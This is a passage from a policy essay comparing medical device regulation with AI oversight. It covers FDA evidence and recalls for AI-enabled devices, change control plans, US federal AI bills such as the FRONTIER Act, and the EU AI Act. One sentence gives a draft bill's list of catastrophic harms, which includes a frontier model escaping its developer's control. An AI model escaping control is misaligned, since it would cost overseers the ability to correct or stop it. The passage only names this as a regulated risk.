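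The European Commission proposed a revision of the Regulation on December 16, 2025. Trevino reports in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that it would relax the classification of some devices and end fixed five-year recertification. Hoogervorst and colleagues object more strongly to another part of the proposal, which would encourage makers of high-risk devices to rely on data from "similar" devices. They warn that new high-risk implants could then enter the market without any clinical evidence.

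This would bring European practice closer to the 510(k) route, but a European maker would be relying on clinical data about an older device, whereas a 510(k) predicate may never have had any. Those data can be enough when the two devices fail in the same ways, but they are of little help when a small design change introduces a new fault. Hoogervorst and colleagues point to new variants of orthopaedic implants that put patients at risk, although their makers had considered them equivalent to earlier ones.

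The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote on the revision in December. As of early December 2026, the revision was not yet law.

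If it becomes law, Europe will depend more on registries to find faults after sale, but some registries combine several variants of an implant under one name, so good results from a common variant can hide failures in a rarer one. Pooling data from several countries would help detect rare problems, but only 68 percent of total knee implants appear in at least two registries in sufficient numbers. Notified bodies can already approve a device on condition that its maker collects more data afterwards, but Hoogervorst and colleagues report that such approvals have been rare.

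## The record of medical devices that contain AI

The evidence from reclassification and from European stents is an imperfect guide to AI because stents and hospital beds, unlike AI systems, cannot be retrained. But device law also covers AI systems that diagnose or treat disease, and enough of them are on sale for researchers to compare the evidence in their regulatory files with later recalls.

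### Numbers and predicates

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on September 5, 2026, according to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 percent) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* also gives a 510(k) share of 96 percent, based on a version of the list with 1,247 entries. The 510(k) share for devices of all kinds was about 98 percent in 2025, so AI developers do not seem to have an unusually easy route.

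These counts are approximate. The FDA warns that its list is not exhaustive, and it seems to add devices some time after authorising them. FDA Law Blog counted 253 devices authorised in 2024, while *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found only 168 on the list in May 2025.

Nearly all of these devices are in class II, and Kim found 16 of 1,247 in class III. Kim explains that the FDA classifies devices mainly by their intended use rather than how they work. Software that analyses snoring is therefore in the same class as software that looks for signs of a stroke. The FDA manages the risks of class II devices through special controls, but the five largest product categories, which contain nearly half of the AI devices, have no special controls that address AI.

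Almarie and colleagues also identified 141 different predicates for the devices cleared in 2024, of which 91 (65 percent) were AI-enabled. All but four of the 141 had reached the market through 510(k). One of Kim's examples of a device whose chain of predicates leads back to products without AI is WRDensity, an AI program cleared in 2020 that assesses breast density on mammograms. Even if an older program has the same intended use, it gives little reason to believe that a new model reads images correctly.

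The predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, about half as long as those in the surgical mesh study. That leaves less time for a fault to appear before another maker cites the device. But recalls of AI devices tend to come early. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 1.2 years from authorisation to recall. The true median is probably longer, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall.

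### Clinical testing in the public files

Windecker and colleagues examined the public files of all 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 percent). Another 218 (24 percent) had no such study, according to their files. For the other 180 (20 percent), it was unclear from the files whether there had been one.

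The 56 percent share is not comparable with the roughly 10 percent of all 510(k) applications that contain clinical data, because the two figures measure different things. A clinical performance study of diagnostic software may only involve running it on stored scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised. The files did not include the design of the other 259. Only 53 of the 903 devices (6 percent) had a study that was clearly prospective.

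Stored scans can be good evidence for some products. If software looks for broken wrists on X-rays, testing it on a few thousand old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses will show how often it is right, at little cost and no risk to patients. But the result may not hold at other hospitals, where patients and scanners differ. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 AI radiology systems, 70 of which performed worse on outside data than on their developers' own. About half of the systems lost 5 percent or less, but a few lost more than 20 percent.

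Doctors need to know whom the maker tested to judge whether a result applies to their patients. Of the 505 studies, 29 percent included information by sex and 23 percent by age group. Makers reported sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the device correctly identifies, for only 36 percent of the devices with a study.

Stored scans also cannot show how doctors will use the software. Kim gives the example of a program that alerts doctors to scans with possible signs of a stroke. The FDA authorised it to help them look at urgent cases first, but doctors who find the alerts reliable may start treating them as diagnoses. Testing for this would require doctors to use the software while making real clinical decisions.

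### Two studies of recalls

Two studies have examined whether AI devices without clinical tests are recalled more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of those events, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

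The recorded recalls came early partly because many of the devices were new, and a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fifth year. But Lee and colleagues also used a method that allows for this, and estimated that 3.4 percent of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2 percent within five. About 41 percent of the five-year risk came in the first year, so the early cluster seems real. The comparison with other 510(k) devices is less reliable, because researchers had followed some of those for up to twelve years, which lowers the share of recalls that are early.

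After adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4 percent of devices with reported validation had a recall, that ratio would mean about 10 percent of the others did.

They did not adjust for whether the product was software alone or included hardware. In the data from Windecker and colleagues, 12.1 percent of products with both software and hardware were recalled, compared with 2.1 percent of standalone software. An ultrasound machine with one AI feature can be recalled because of a faulty cable, which no test of the AI would have found. If makers of such machines are also less likely to report a study of the AI feature, hardware could explain part of the odds ratio.

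The same problem affects the study's finding that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. But large companies may also sell more devices and have more customers to notice a fault.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did account for hardware in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They reused Windecker and colleagues' data on 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled, and added adverse event reports and European safety notices. The last column of the table gives their model's estimate for a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems. The brackets show the range that has a 95 percent probability under the model.

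| Clinical study in the public file | Devices with a recall | Estimated chance of a recall within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 13 of 505 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| None conducted | 17 of 218 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Not stated | 13 of 180 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

Before adjustment, devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but most of that gap disappears in the model. The main result is a hazard ratio of 1.39 for devices whose files did not say whether they had been studied, compared with devices that had. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a slightly lower risk, no difference, or a risk more than three times as high. Ren and colleagues still counted this as evidence of increased risk, because they required only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above 1. With more than 30 variables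 in the study, some will meet that low threshold by chance.

The result is also weak evidence against a link. Because there were so few recalls, the model is designed to shrink small associations towards zero. It also adjusts for problems reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing causes those problems, and the problems cause recalls, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

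These papers are not independent evidence. Ren and colleagues used the same devices and recalls as Windecker and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues worked from the same FDA list a few months later, so most of their devices must be the same too. Grouping the devices with no study and those with no information gives an unadjusted odds ratio of about 3.1 in the Windecker data. This is close to Lee's 2.8, as one would expect from overlapping samples.

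All three papers also rely on public summaries, which may omit studies that were done. Lee's study would probably count a device with an omitted study as having no validation. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller. But careful companies may both write fuller summaries and build better products. In that case, the missing study would be a sign of a careless company, not the cause of the recall.

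The reasons for the recalls slightly strengthen the case for testing. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports that software design caused 42 percent of 162 recalls of AI devices, compared with 7 percent of other 510(k) recalls. Testing before sale can reveal design faults, but this category includes ordinary programming bugs, which a clinical study might miss and a good software test would catch.

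Based on these studies, untested AI devices probably have more recalls than tested ones, but the studies do not show how much a study before sale would reduce the difference.

### Updates and change control plans

Requiring a new 510(k) clearance for each significant change works for a catheter tip, because an engineer can say which part changed and what the change might affect. But retraining an AI model can change its answers for every patient, including answers that used to be correct, while the description of the product stays the same.

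Makers of AI devices have rarely reported retraining them on new data. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that 101 of 416 devices had been updated at least once by mid-2023, but that makers had reported retraining only six. Most of the other updates added functions or marketing claims. The need for a new submission may have discouraged retraining, but the cost of new data may have too.

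Wu and colleagues trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, using data from three hospitals. They scored the models by the area under the curve (a coin toss scores 0.5). A model from the National Institutes of Health hospital in Maryland scored 0.835 there but only 0.645 at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Retraining it on 5,000 X-rays from Boston raised its score there to 0.883 but lowered its score in Maryland to 0.691. The other pairs of hospitals showed the same pattern. On average, retraining raised the score at the new hospital by 0.075 and lowered it at the original one by 0.176.

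A maker may therefore leave some hospitals with a poor product if it never updates its model, but may harm patients elsewhere if it does. In 2022, Congress responded by giving the FDA express authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker submits the plan with its original application and can later make the planned changes without a new review. *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center brief (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), lists the plan's three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must stay within the device's intended use and maintain or improve its safety and effectiveness.

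Suppose a company sells the NIH model and wants to adapt it for new customers. Its plan might look like this:

- **Changes:** The company may retrain the model on 5,000 X-rays from a new hospital. It will still only look for collapsed lungs.
- **Protocol:** The company will test the new version on X-rays that it kept out of training, from both the new hospital and the original one. It will release the version only if the score is at least 0.85 at the new hospital and has not fallen at the original one.
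- **Impact assessment:** Gains at one hospital may reduce accuracy at another. If that happens, the company will keep the old version.

Given Wu and colleagues' results, the Boston update would fail in Maryland, and the company could not release it. If the protocol required a test only in Boston, the update would pass easily, and patients in Maryland would receive a much worse product. A better plan might let each hospital have its own version. How much assurance a plan provides depends heavily on which tests it requires, and the FDA must judge those tests before anyone has seen a result.

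Kim doubts that such plans suit AI at all. Programmers who fix ordinary software know which function they are changing, but in a learned model even a different set of random starting values can alter performance drastically. This is a good objection to a plan that only describes the change, but a weaker one to a plan that requires tests of the finished model, since tests can detect a loss of accuracy whatever caused it. The company still needs fresh test data, because if it tries twenty versions on the same X-rays and releases the best, that version's score will be partly due to luck.

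So far, plans are fairly uncommon. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 device summaries from 2024. In Chen and colleagues' figures, software changes caused only 7 of the 162 AI recalls, but so little retraining is on record that this is weak evidence of how safe frequent updates would be.

### More testing before sale or more monitoring afterwards

Kim's objection to updates is part of a broader argument that the equivalence test does not fit machine learning. The test assumes that two products with the same technological characteristics will behave alike, but two AI models can behave differently even if they share a design and training data. In one experiment that Kim cites, researchers repeatedly retrained a language model called BERT, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. A reviewer can therefore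 infer very little about how a new device will behave from the fact that it uses the same kind of model as its predicate.

This undermines the comparison of designs, but reviewers can still compare results. Kim proposes letting an AI device claim a predicate only if it performs at least as well as the predicate on recently collected data that was not used to train the device. For radiology software, such a test would be fairly cheap, and it would provide performance data for many of the 218 devices with no clinical performance study. It would not help much if the predicate was inaccurate, or if the predicate only displayed images and made no diagnoses to compare. Kim's more ambitious proposals are to regulate medical AI as a drug or to create a new FDA centre for it.

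In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a Paragon Health Institute paper, Coleman and Pencina (2025) put more weight on what happens after sale. They call premarket validation necessary but not sufficient, because some faults appear only after months of use. But they oppose adding a more extensive safety review on top of the FDA's, because they think it would delay useful devices and favour rich hospitals.

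Their plan covers only devices that can give different outputs for identical inputs and could cause meaningful harm. Devices that adapt to new data would undergo their original tests again at intervals, which would grow longer if the results stayed stable. For devices whose outputs vary because of how they are built, hospitals would record errors and safety events during actual use. Hospitals with the same device would pool their results in a registry, which could show that the device was failing in one place and working in another.

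The definition of an unpredictable device seems too narrow. The NIH model in Wu's experiment always gives the same answer for the same X-ray, so it would apparently need no extra monitoring, yet it did badly on X-rays from Boston. Repeating the original tests would not reveal this problem, because the X-rays in those tests came from Maryland. Coleman and Pencina also allow for further tests with hospitals' own data, which would be more useful for many devices.

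Participation would also be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect makers to join because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. This expectation is more plausible for AI than for many high-risk devices, since nearly all AI devices have 510(k) clearance, which does not block most injury suits. But a start-up with few assets has less to fear, and a maker that suspects its product is weak has a reason to stay out. The FDA may struggle to make up for the makers that don't join, since its staff was nearly 15 percent smaller in September 2025 than in 2023, according to Sandalow and colleagues.

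Kim accepts that monitoring is useful if it supplements testing before sale, so the disagreement is over whether the FDA's present review is a sound enough base. The public files support Kim's view on this point. When a maker has done no clinical performance study, monitoring produces the first clinical results, using patients who may not know that they are part of a test. The early recalls also support Kim's view, since faults that appear within a year of sale are the ones a modest study is most likely to find. Monitoring is still the only way to find out what happens when patients, scanners or doctors' habits change.

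Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a clearance expires unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. A maker could still withdraw its product to avoid a study, as many makers of vaginal mesh did, but it could not keep selling the device while the study remained unfinished.

### FDA policy in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's guidance on change control plans, which it finalised in December 2024 and refined in 2025, is the recent change with the clearest practical effect. It requires some additional proof at the start, because the maker must justify its tests in advance, but less proof at each update, because the maker judges the results without sending them to the FDA. This reduces the total burden for a company that would otherwise have applied for clearance of each new version.

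Draft FDA guidance from January 2025, by contrast, asks makers of AI devices for more information about performance, possible bias and plans for monitoring, and for labels that explain what the AI does. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the following twelve months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Kim notes that the FDA's guidance encourages validation without setting standards or explicit requirements for it, so even a final version might raise expectations more than it raises the legal minimum.

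In August 2026, the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. No device on the market yet uses it in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. Under the paper's proposal, the FDA's expectations would depend on how independently a device acts and how serious its clinical role is. Before sale, a device would go through a "competency assessment", which the law firm Katten describes as benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. The assessment is loosely based on how the medical profession examines and licenses doctors. After sale, makers might have to monitor both their own product and the general-purpose model underneath it, which another company may change.

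Requiring clinical confirmation would demand more evidence than the makers of many AI devices have supplied so far. But the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out, and it has not changed what any maker must prove. It poses 26 questions and drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two-part approach to risk, but warned that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access or discourage investment. The FDA would also have to fit any new assessment into its existing routes. It once piloted a streamlined route for software from nine trusted companies, but conceded at the end that the idea went beyond its legal authority.

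The most important question about software that advises doctors is whether the FDA reviews it at all. The 2016 Cures Act excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device, on conditions that include letting doctors see and check the basis for each recommendation. The FDA requires no proof for products that qualify. In 2022, the agency narrowed the exclusion with guidance indicating that software may not qualify if it is used for urgent decisions or relies on complex and opaque algorithms. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has warned that this interpretation could discourage companies from adding advanced but low-risk AI to medical records.

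Sandalow and colleagues report that some AI developers avoid explicit medical claims, or present their tools as wellness products, to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction. If the FDA requires more proof for the AI devices it regulates, more developers may do the same, and patients would then use tools that no regulator had reviewed.

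## How much proof AI laws and bills ask for

Most AI systems are not medical devices, and no general US federal law requires developers to prove them safe before release. The White House and members of Congress have proposed national rules. The European Union (EU) has passed a law but postponed its main duties for high-risk systems. These laws and proposals differ widely in who must prove that a system is safe, how strong the proof must be, what data it must use, and when it is due.

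### The White House's "minimally burdensome" standard

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of differing state laws. The phrase resembles the "least burdensome" clauses in device law, which limit the evidence the FDA may request when it decides whether a device meets an approval standard. The order contains no safety standard and gives no agency the task of deciding whether a system is safe, so its wording can only limit how demanding the future standard will be.

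Most of the order concerns the states. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to identify the "onerous" ones. States with such laws may lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, so these laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress.

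The White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on March 20, 2026. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes it as a direct follow-up to the order. Like the order, the framework seeks a minimally burdensome national standard. Its recommendations are not binding. It cautions against vague standards and open-ended liability, according to Crossan, Franco and Serafino's *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

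The concern about vague standards is reasonable, since a company cannot show that it meets a standard nobody has defined. As Shavell's models imply, limiting liability is riskier when the law also requires little proof before release, because developers then have less reason to test their products.

In June 2026, another executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of advanced models (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Because developers can decline a review, the order places no burden of proof on them.

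### Audits without approval

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the White House documents, the draft contains a safety standard. The standard applies to frontier models, which the draft defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

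The standard requires a developer's safeguards to be good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It counts only if the model causes it in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

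In an invented example, a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. It meets the standard if the probability of catastrophe is below 2 percent. The expected harm is $10 billion at 1 percent and $30 billion at 3 percent. No existing test can measure such a probability that precisely, and the draft does not specify how confident anyone must be in the estimate. Device law also weighs probable benefits against probable risks, but it requires the manufacturer to provide "reasonable assurance", so doubt counts against the device.

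The draft's standard is also the lowest that a regulator could sensibly accept in Henry and Ottaviani's model, because it sets the threshold where expected benefit equals expected harm. The standard could be even lower in practice, depending on how one counts benefits. If older models would provide $15 billion of the $20 billion anyway, the new model adds only $5 billion, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is too high. The draft refers only to "the model's anticipated benefits", which a developer could take to mean the full $20 billion.

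Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have the heaviest duties:

- Within a year of enactment, they would publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they would have to follow it.
- By the time they release a new model, they would publish their risk assessments and the results. Smaller frontier developers would have to do this too, if their revenue exceeds $50 million.
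- Twice a year, an independent verification organisation with a federal licence would judge whether their safeguards meet the standard. The developer would choose and hire this organisation.

None of these steps is an approval, so a developer could publish poor results and release the model the same day, unless its own framework ruled that out. It could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing an audit, withholding records or breaking its framework, but failing the benefit and risk standard is not on the draft's list of violations. After an audit, the developer must report what corrective action it has taken, "if any", although regulations under the Act could make some corrections compulsory. As drafted, the standard binds the verifier more directly than the developer, because a verifier loses its licence if models it has verified fail to meet it.

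The draft would also bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of any AI model, not just frontier models. It would not affect common-law injury suits or state laws on how people use AI. The bar would start at enactment, but the first frameworks and audits might not come until a year later. Both the bar and the federal duties would end after three years unless Congress renewed them, which leaves time for about four rounds of audits.

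### A power to stop a model

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's part on frontier models into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on July 23, 2026. It keeps the benefit and risk standard but changes much of the rest.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that licensed verifiers assess | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, over three years |
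| Agency power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws it overrides | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | New duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Expiry | After three years | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order restricting the model's development, release or internal use, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

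The FRONTIER Act reverses the burden of proof in device law, which falls on the maker. A developer may proceed unless the government can show that a catastrophe is present or impending. The government's new power is closer to the FDA's rarely used power to order a recall than to premarket approval, although it can also be used on a model that is still in development.

A model could therefore fail the standard and stay on the market. Suppose the verifier concludes that the hypothetical model has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next several years. Its expected harm would exceed its benefits, but the Secretary could issue an order only after finding the risk "present or impending". The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

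The bill counts only harm from a single incident. Injuries from the DePuy hip would not have counted, however many there were, because the hip failed in one patient at a time. An AI system that gave slightly wrong advice to millions of people could do similar harm without meeting the bill's definition.

Two other details could reduce how much proof developers supply. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so Congress would have to act to cover smaller or cheaper models if they became capable of catastrophic harm. The very largest developers would not need to hire a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients, so slow licensing would delay the assessments.

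Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it relies on licensed verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, which leaves room for methods to improve. That is an advantage because AI tests soon become outdated. But the verifiers would resemble Europe's notified bodies, and specialist panels have often disputed those bodies' assessments of medical devices. The bill would also give verifiers near-complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct, so their main reason to be rigorous would be fear of losing their licence. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

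Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the lack of a route for whistleblowers. Such a route matters for evidence as well as fairness, because a verifier sees a company from outside, while staff may know about a test result that was never put in the file.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

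### The Senate draft and Amodei's proposal

Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft bill in September 2026. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Reuters, as cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

A duty of care usually requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Someone else normally has to prove that the company failed to do so, often after the harm has happened. A power to block models could require the developer to show that its model is safe before release, much like premarket approval, or require the government to show that the model is unsafe, much like the emergency orders in the House bill. In either case, the law would need to define "unsafe" to establish what must be proved.

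Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

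Amodei's proposal would apply earlier than device law does. A pacemaker cannot hurt patients while it sits in the factory, so a check before sale is usually early enough. The proposal addresses risks that might arise while a company trains a model or uses it internally. The waiting period would give evaluators time to find problems before the stronger model influences its successor, though it would not itself require proof of anything.

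David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example by supporting rules that new competitors cannot afford to meet. Anthropic is one of the largest AI companies, so the suspicion is fair, and demanding rules have kept new firms out of medical device markets before. Rogers found that new firms entered those markets much more often after the FDA stopped requiring PMAs.

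Whether Amodei's plan would have that effect depends on which companies it covers. Thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would put most of the costs on Anthropic and its largest rivals, and few on start-ups. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if the thresholds covered every developer. Either way, Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but it does not show that outside testing is unnecessary.

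### What the EU's AI Act requires before sale

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to show before sale that the systems meet safety requirements. The Act defines AI as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device or lift, or if it has a listed use, such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing or border control. A maker can decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasoning.

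A company that wants to sell software that ranks job applicants must identify the risks, including discrimination, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Its data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Before sale, it must test the software against measures and thresholds it set in advance. It also needs a quality management system, a technical file, automatic logs, instructions for employers, and a way for people to oversee the software.

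The company then checks its own work. It signs a declaration that the software meets the requirements, adds the CE mark and enters the product in an EU database. No outside body has to read the technical file before sale. The company would have to document much more than Goldenhot did for its armpit thermometer, but Goldenhot could not start selling until the FDA agreed with its case.

For most uses on the list, the maker assesses its own system. The maker of a biometric system, such as one that recognises faces, may do this only if it fully applies recognised technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body. AI in products that already need an outside assessment goes through that assessment, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements.

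The Act also requires makers to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. Authorities can inspect the file, order corrections or take a system off the market. Fines for breaking the requirements can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A significant change requires a new assessment, but a learning system does not need one for changes the maker planned and documented at the start. This exception works much like the FDA's change control plans.

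A frontier model is not automatically a high-risk system under the Act. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These rules also do not require anyone to approve a model before release.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. For high-risk systems, the law mainly delays when duties begin. Duties for the listed uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but will now begin on December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

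The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The Act uses words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" without attaching numbers to them. Without the standards, a company has to guess what these words mean and may pay for the wrong tests, as can already happen to device makers in the EU. Waiting for the standards could therefore improve the evidence as well as save money.

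The delay also exempts more systems from the requirements. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Device law made a similar allowance in 1976 for products already on the market, and makers of surgical mesh and metal hips were still relying on their devices' resemblance to such products decades later. The AI Act does not let a new system qualify for the exemption by resembling an old one, so the effect should be more limited.

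Besides relaxing the law, the Omnibus banned apps that use AI to create fake nude images of people, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

### Where the wording differs from the device clauses

To work as Congress described, a "least burdensome" clause needs a fixed standard and someone who decides whether a product meets it. Few of the AI laws and bills contain both.

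| Text | Safety standard | Who must be satisfied before release |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence | The FDA, for devices that need review |
| December 2025 order | None | Nobody |
| June draft and FRONTIER Act | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer |
| EU AI Act, for systems it defines as high-risk | Listed requirements, including acceptable remaining risk | Usually the maker, sometimes a notified body |

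The part of the AI Act that requires a notified body most closely matches device law. The House texts have a standard, but no regulator applies it before release. The FRONTIER Act has no clause requiring the government to ask for as little evidence as possible. It does require the Commerce Secretary to apply any relevant methods the Secretary has published, and to give written reasons before issuing a final order. FDA reviewers must similarly justify their requests for data.

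Because the wording differs, the device clauses are a limited guide to the White House's approach. Congress could tell the FDA to request less evidence and still claim that the approval standard was unchanged, but nobody can claim that about a "minimally burdensome" AI standard, because no earlier standard exists. Congress could satisfy the phrase with either a strict rule that avoids needless paperwork or a rule that requires almost nothing. The White House order suggests the second reading, since it states that AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation".

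An AI law could also treat lawsuits differently from device law, as the House texts show. The June draft expressly preserves common law remedies, so a developer that passed its audits would not gain the protection that *Riegel* gives to makers of PMA devices. The FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws but does not mention common law. It overrides state laws and any "other requirement" on the subjects it covers, and in *Riegel* the Supreme Court read "requirements" to include duties that courts enforce through injury suits. Ordinary negligence claims would probably survive, because the Act's override covers only disclosure, audits and incident reports. A claim that a developer failed to disclose a catastrophic risk would be less likely to survive.

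### The case for low burdens and the replies

In its order, the White House argues that 50 sets of state rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups. That is a good reason for a single national rule, but that rule could still be strict. The 1976 law in which Congress created premarket approval for medical devices also barred states from adding their own device requirements.

State laws on frontier models may also conflict less than the order suggests. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the bill's override is aimed at "closely related" laws in California, New York and Illinois. If so, a company can probably do much of the same work to comply with all three. The bill forbids "new" obligations, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers laws that states have already passed, but the summary makes clear that the bill's sponsors intend it to.

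The argument about small firms has better evidence. A test that costs $1 million is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but may be unaffordable for a start-up. The House texts address this by reserving their heaviest duties for the largest developers. The EU's AI Act simplifies some duties for small firms but does not exempt them, so a start-up selling hiring software must meet largely the same requirements as a multinational. But exempting small firms has a drawback, because lawsuits deter them least, as Shavell's work on firms with few assets shows. The House approach is therefore reasonable only while small firms cannot afford to train a dangerous model.

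The order also describes AI as a race with adversaries, and supporters of light rules often name China as the main rival. This argument is stronger against rules that delay developers longer. Publishing a risk assessment at release takes staff time, but neither that nor a twice-yearly audit need delay the model. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than the FDA's average of 127 days for a 510(k), but it is long in a field where companies release new models every few weeks. The objection about China therefore applies more strongly to Amodei's plan than to the House bill.

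Some safety duties would help American companies compete. Both House texts require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a foreign rival that stole them could run the model without paying to train it.

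## Whether the device record applies to high-risk AI systems

The argument from medical devices to AI has four premises:

1. When the law asks makers for less proof, they produce less evidence.
2. When makers produce less evidence, their products do more harm.
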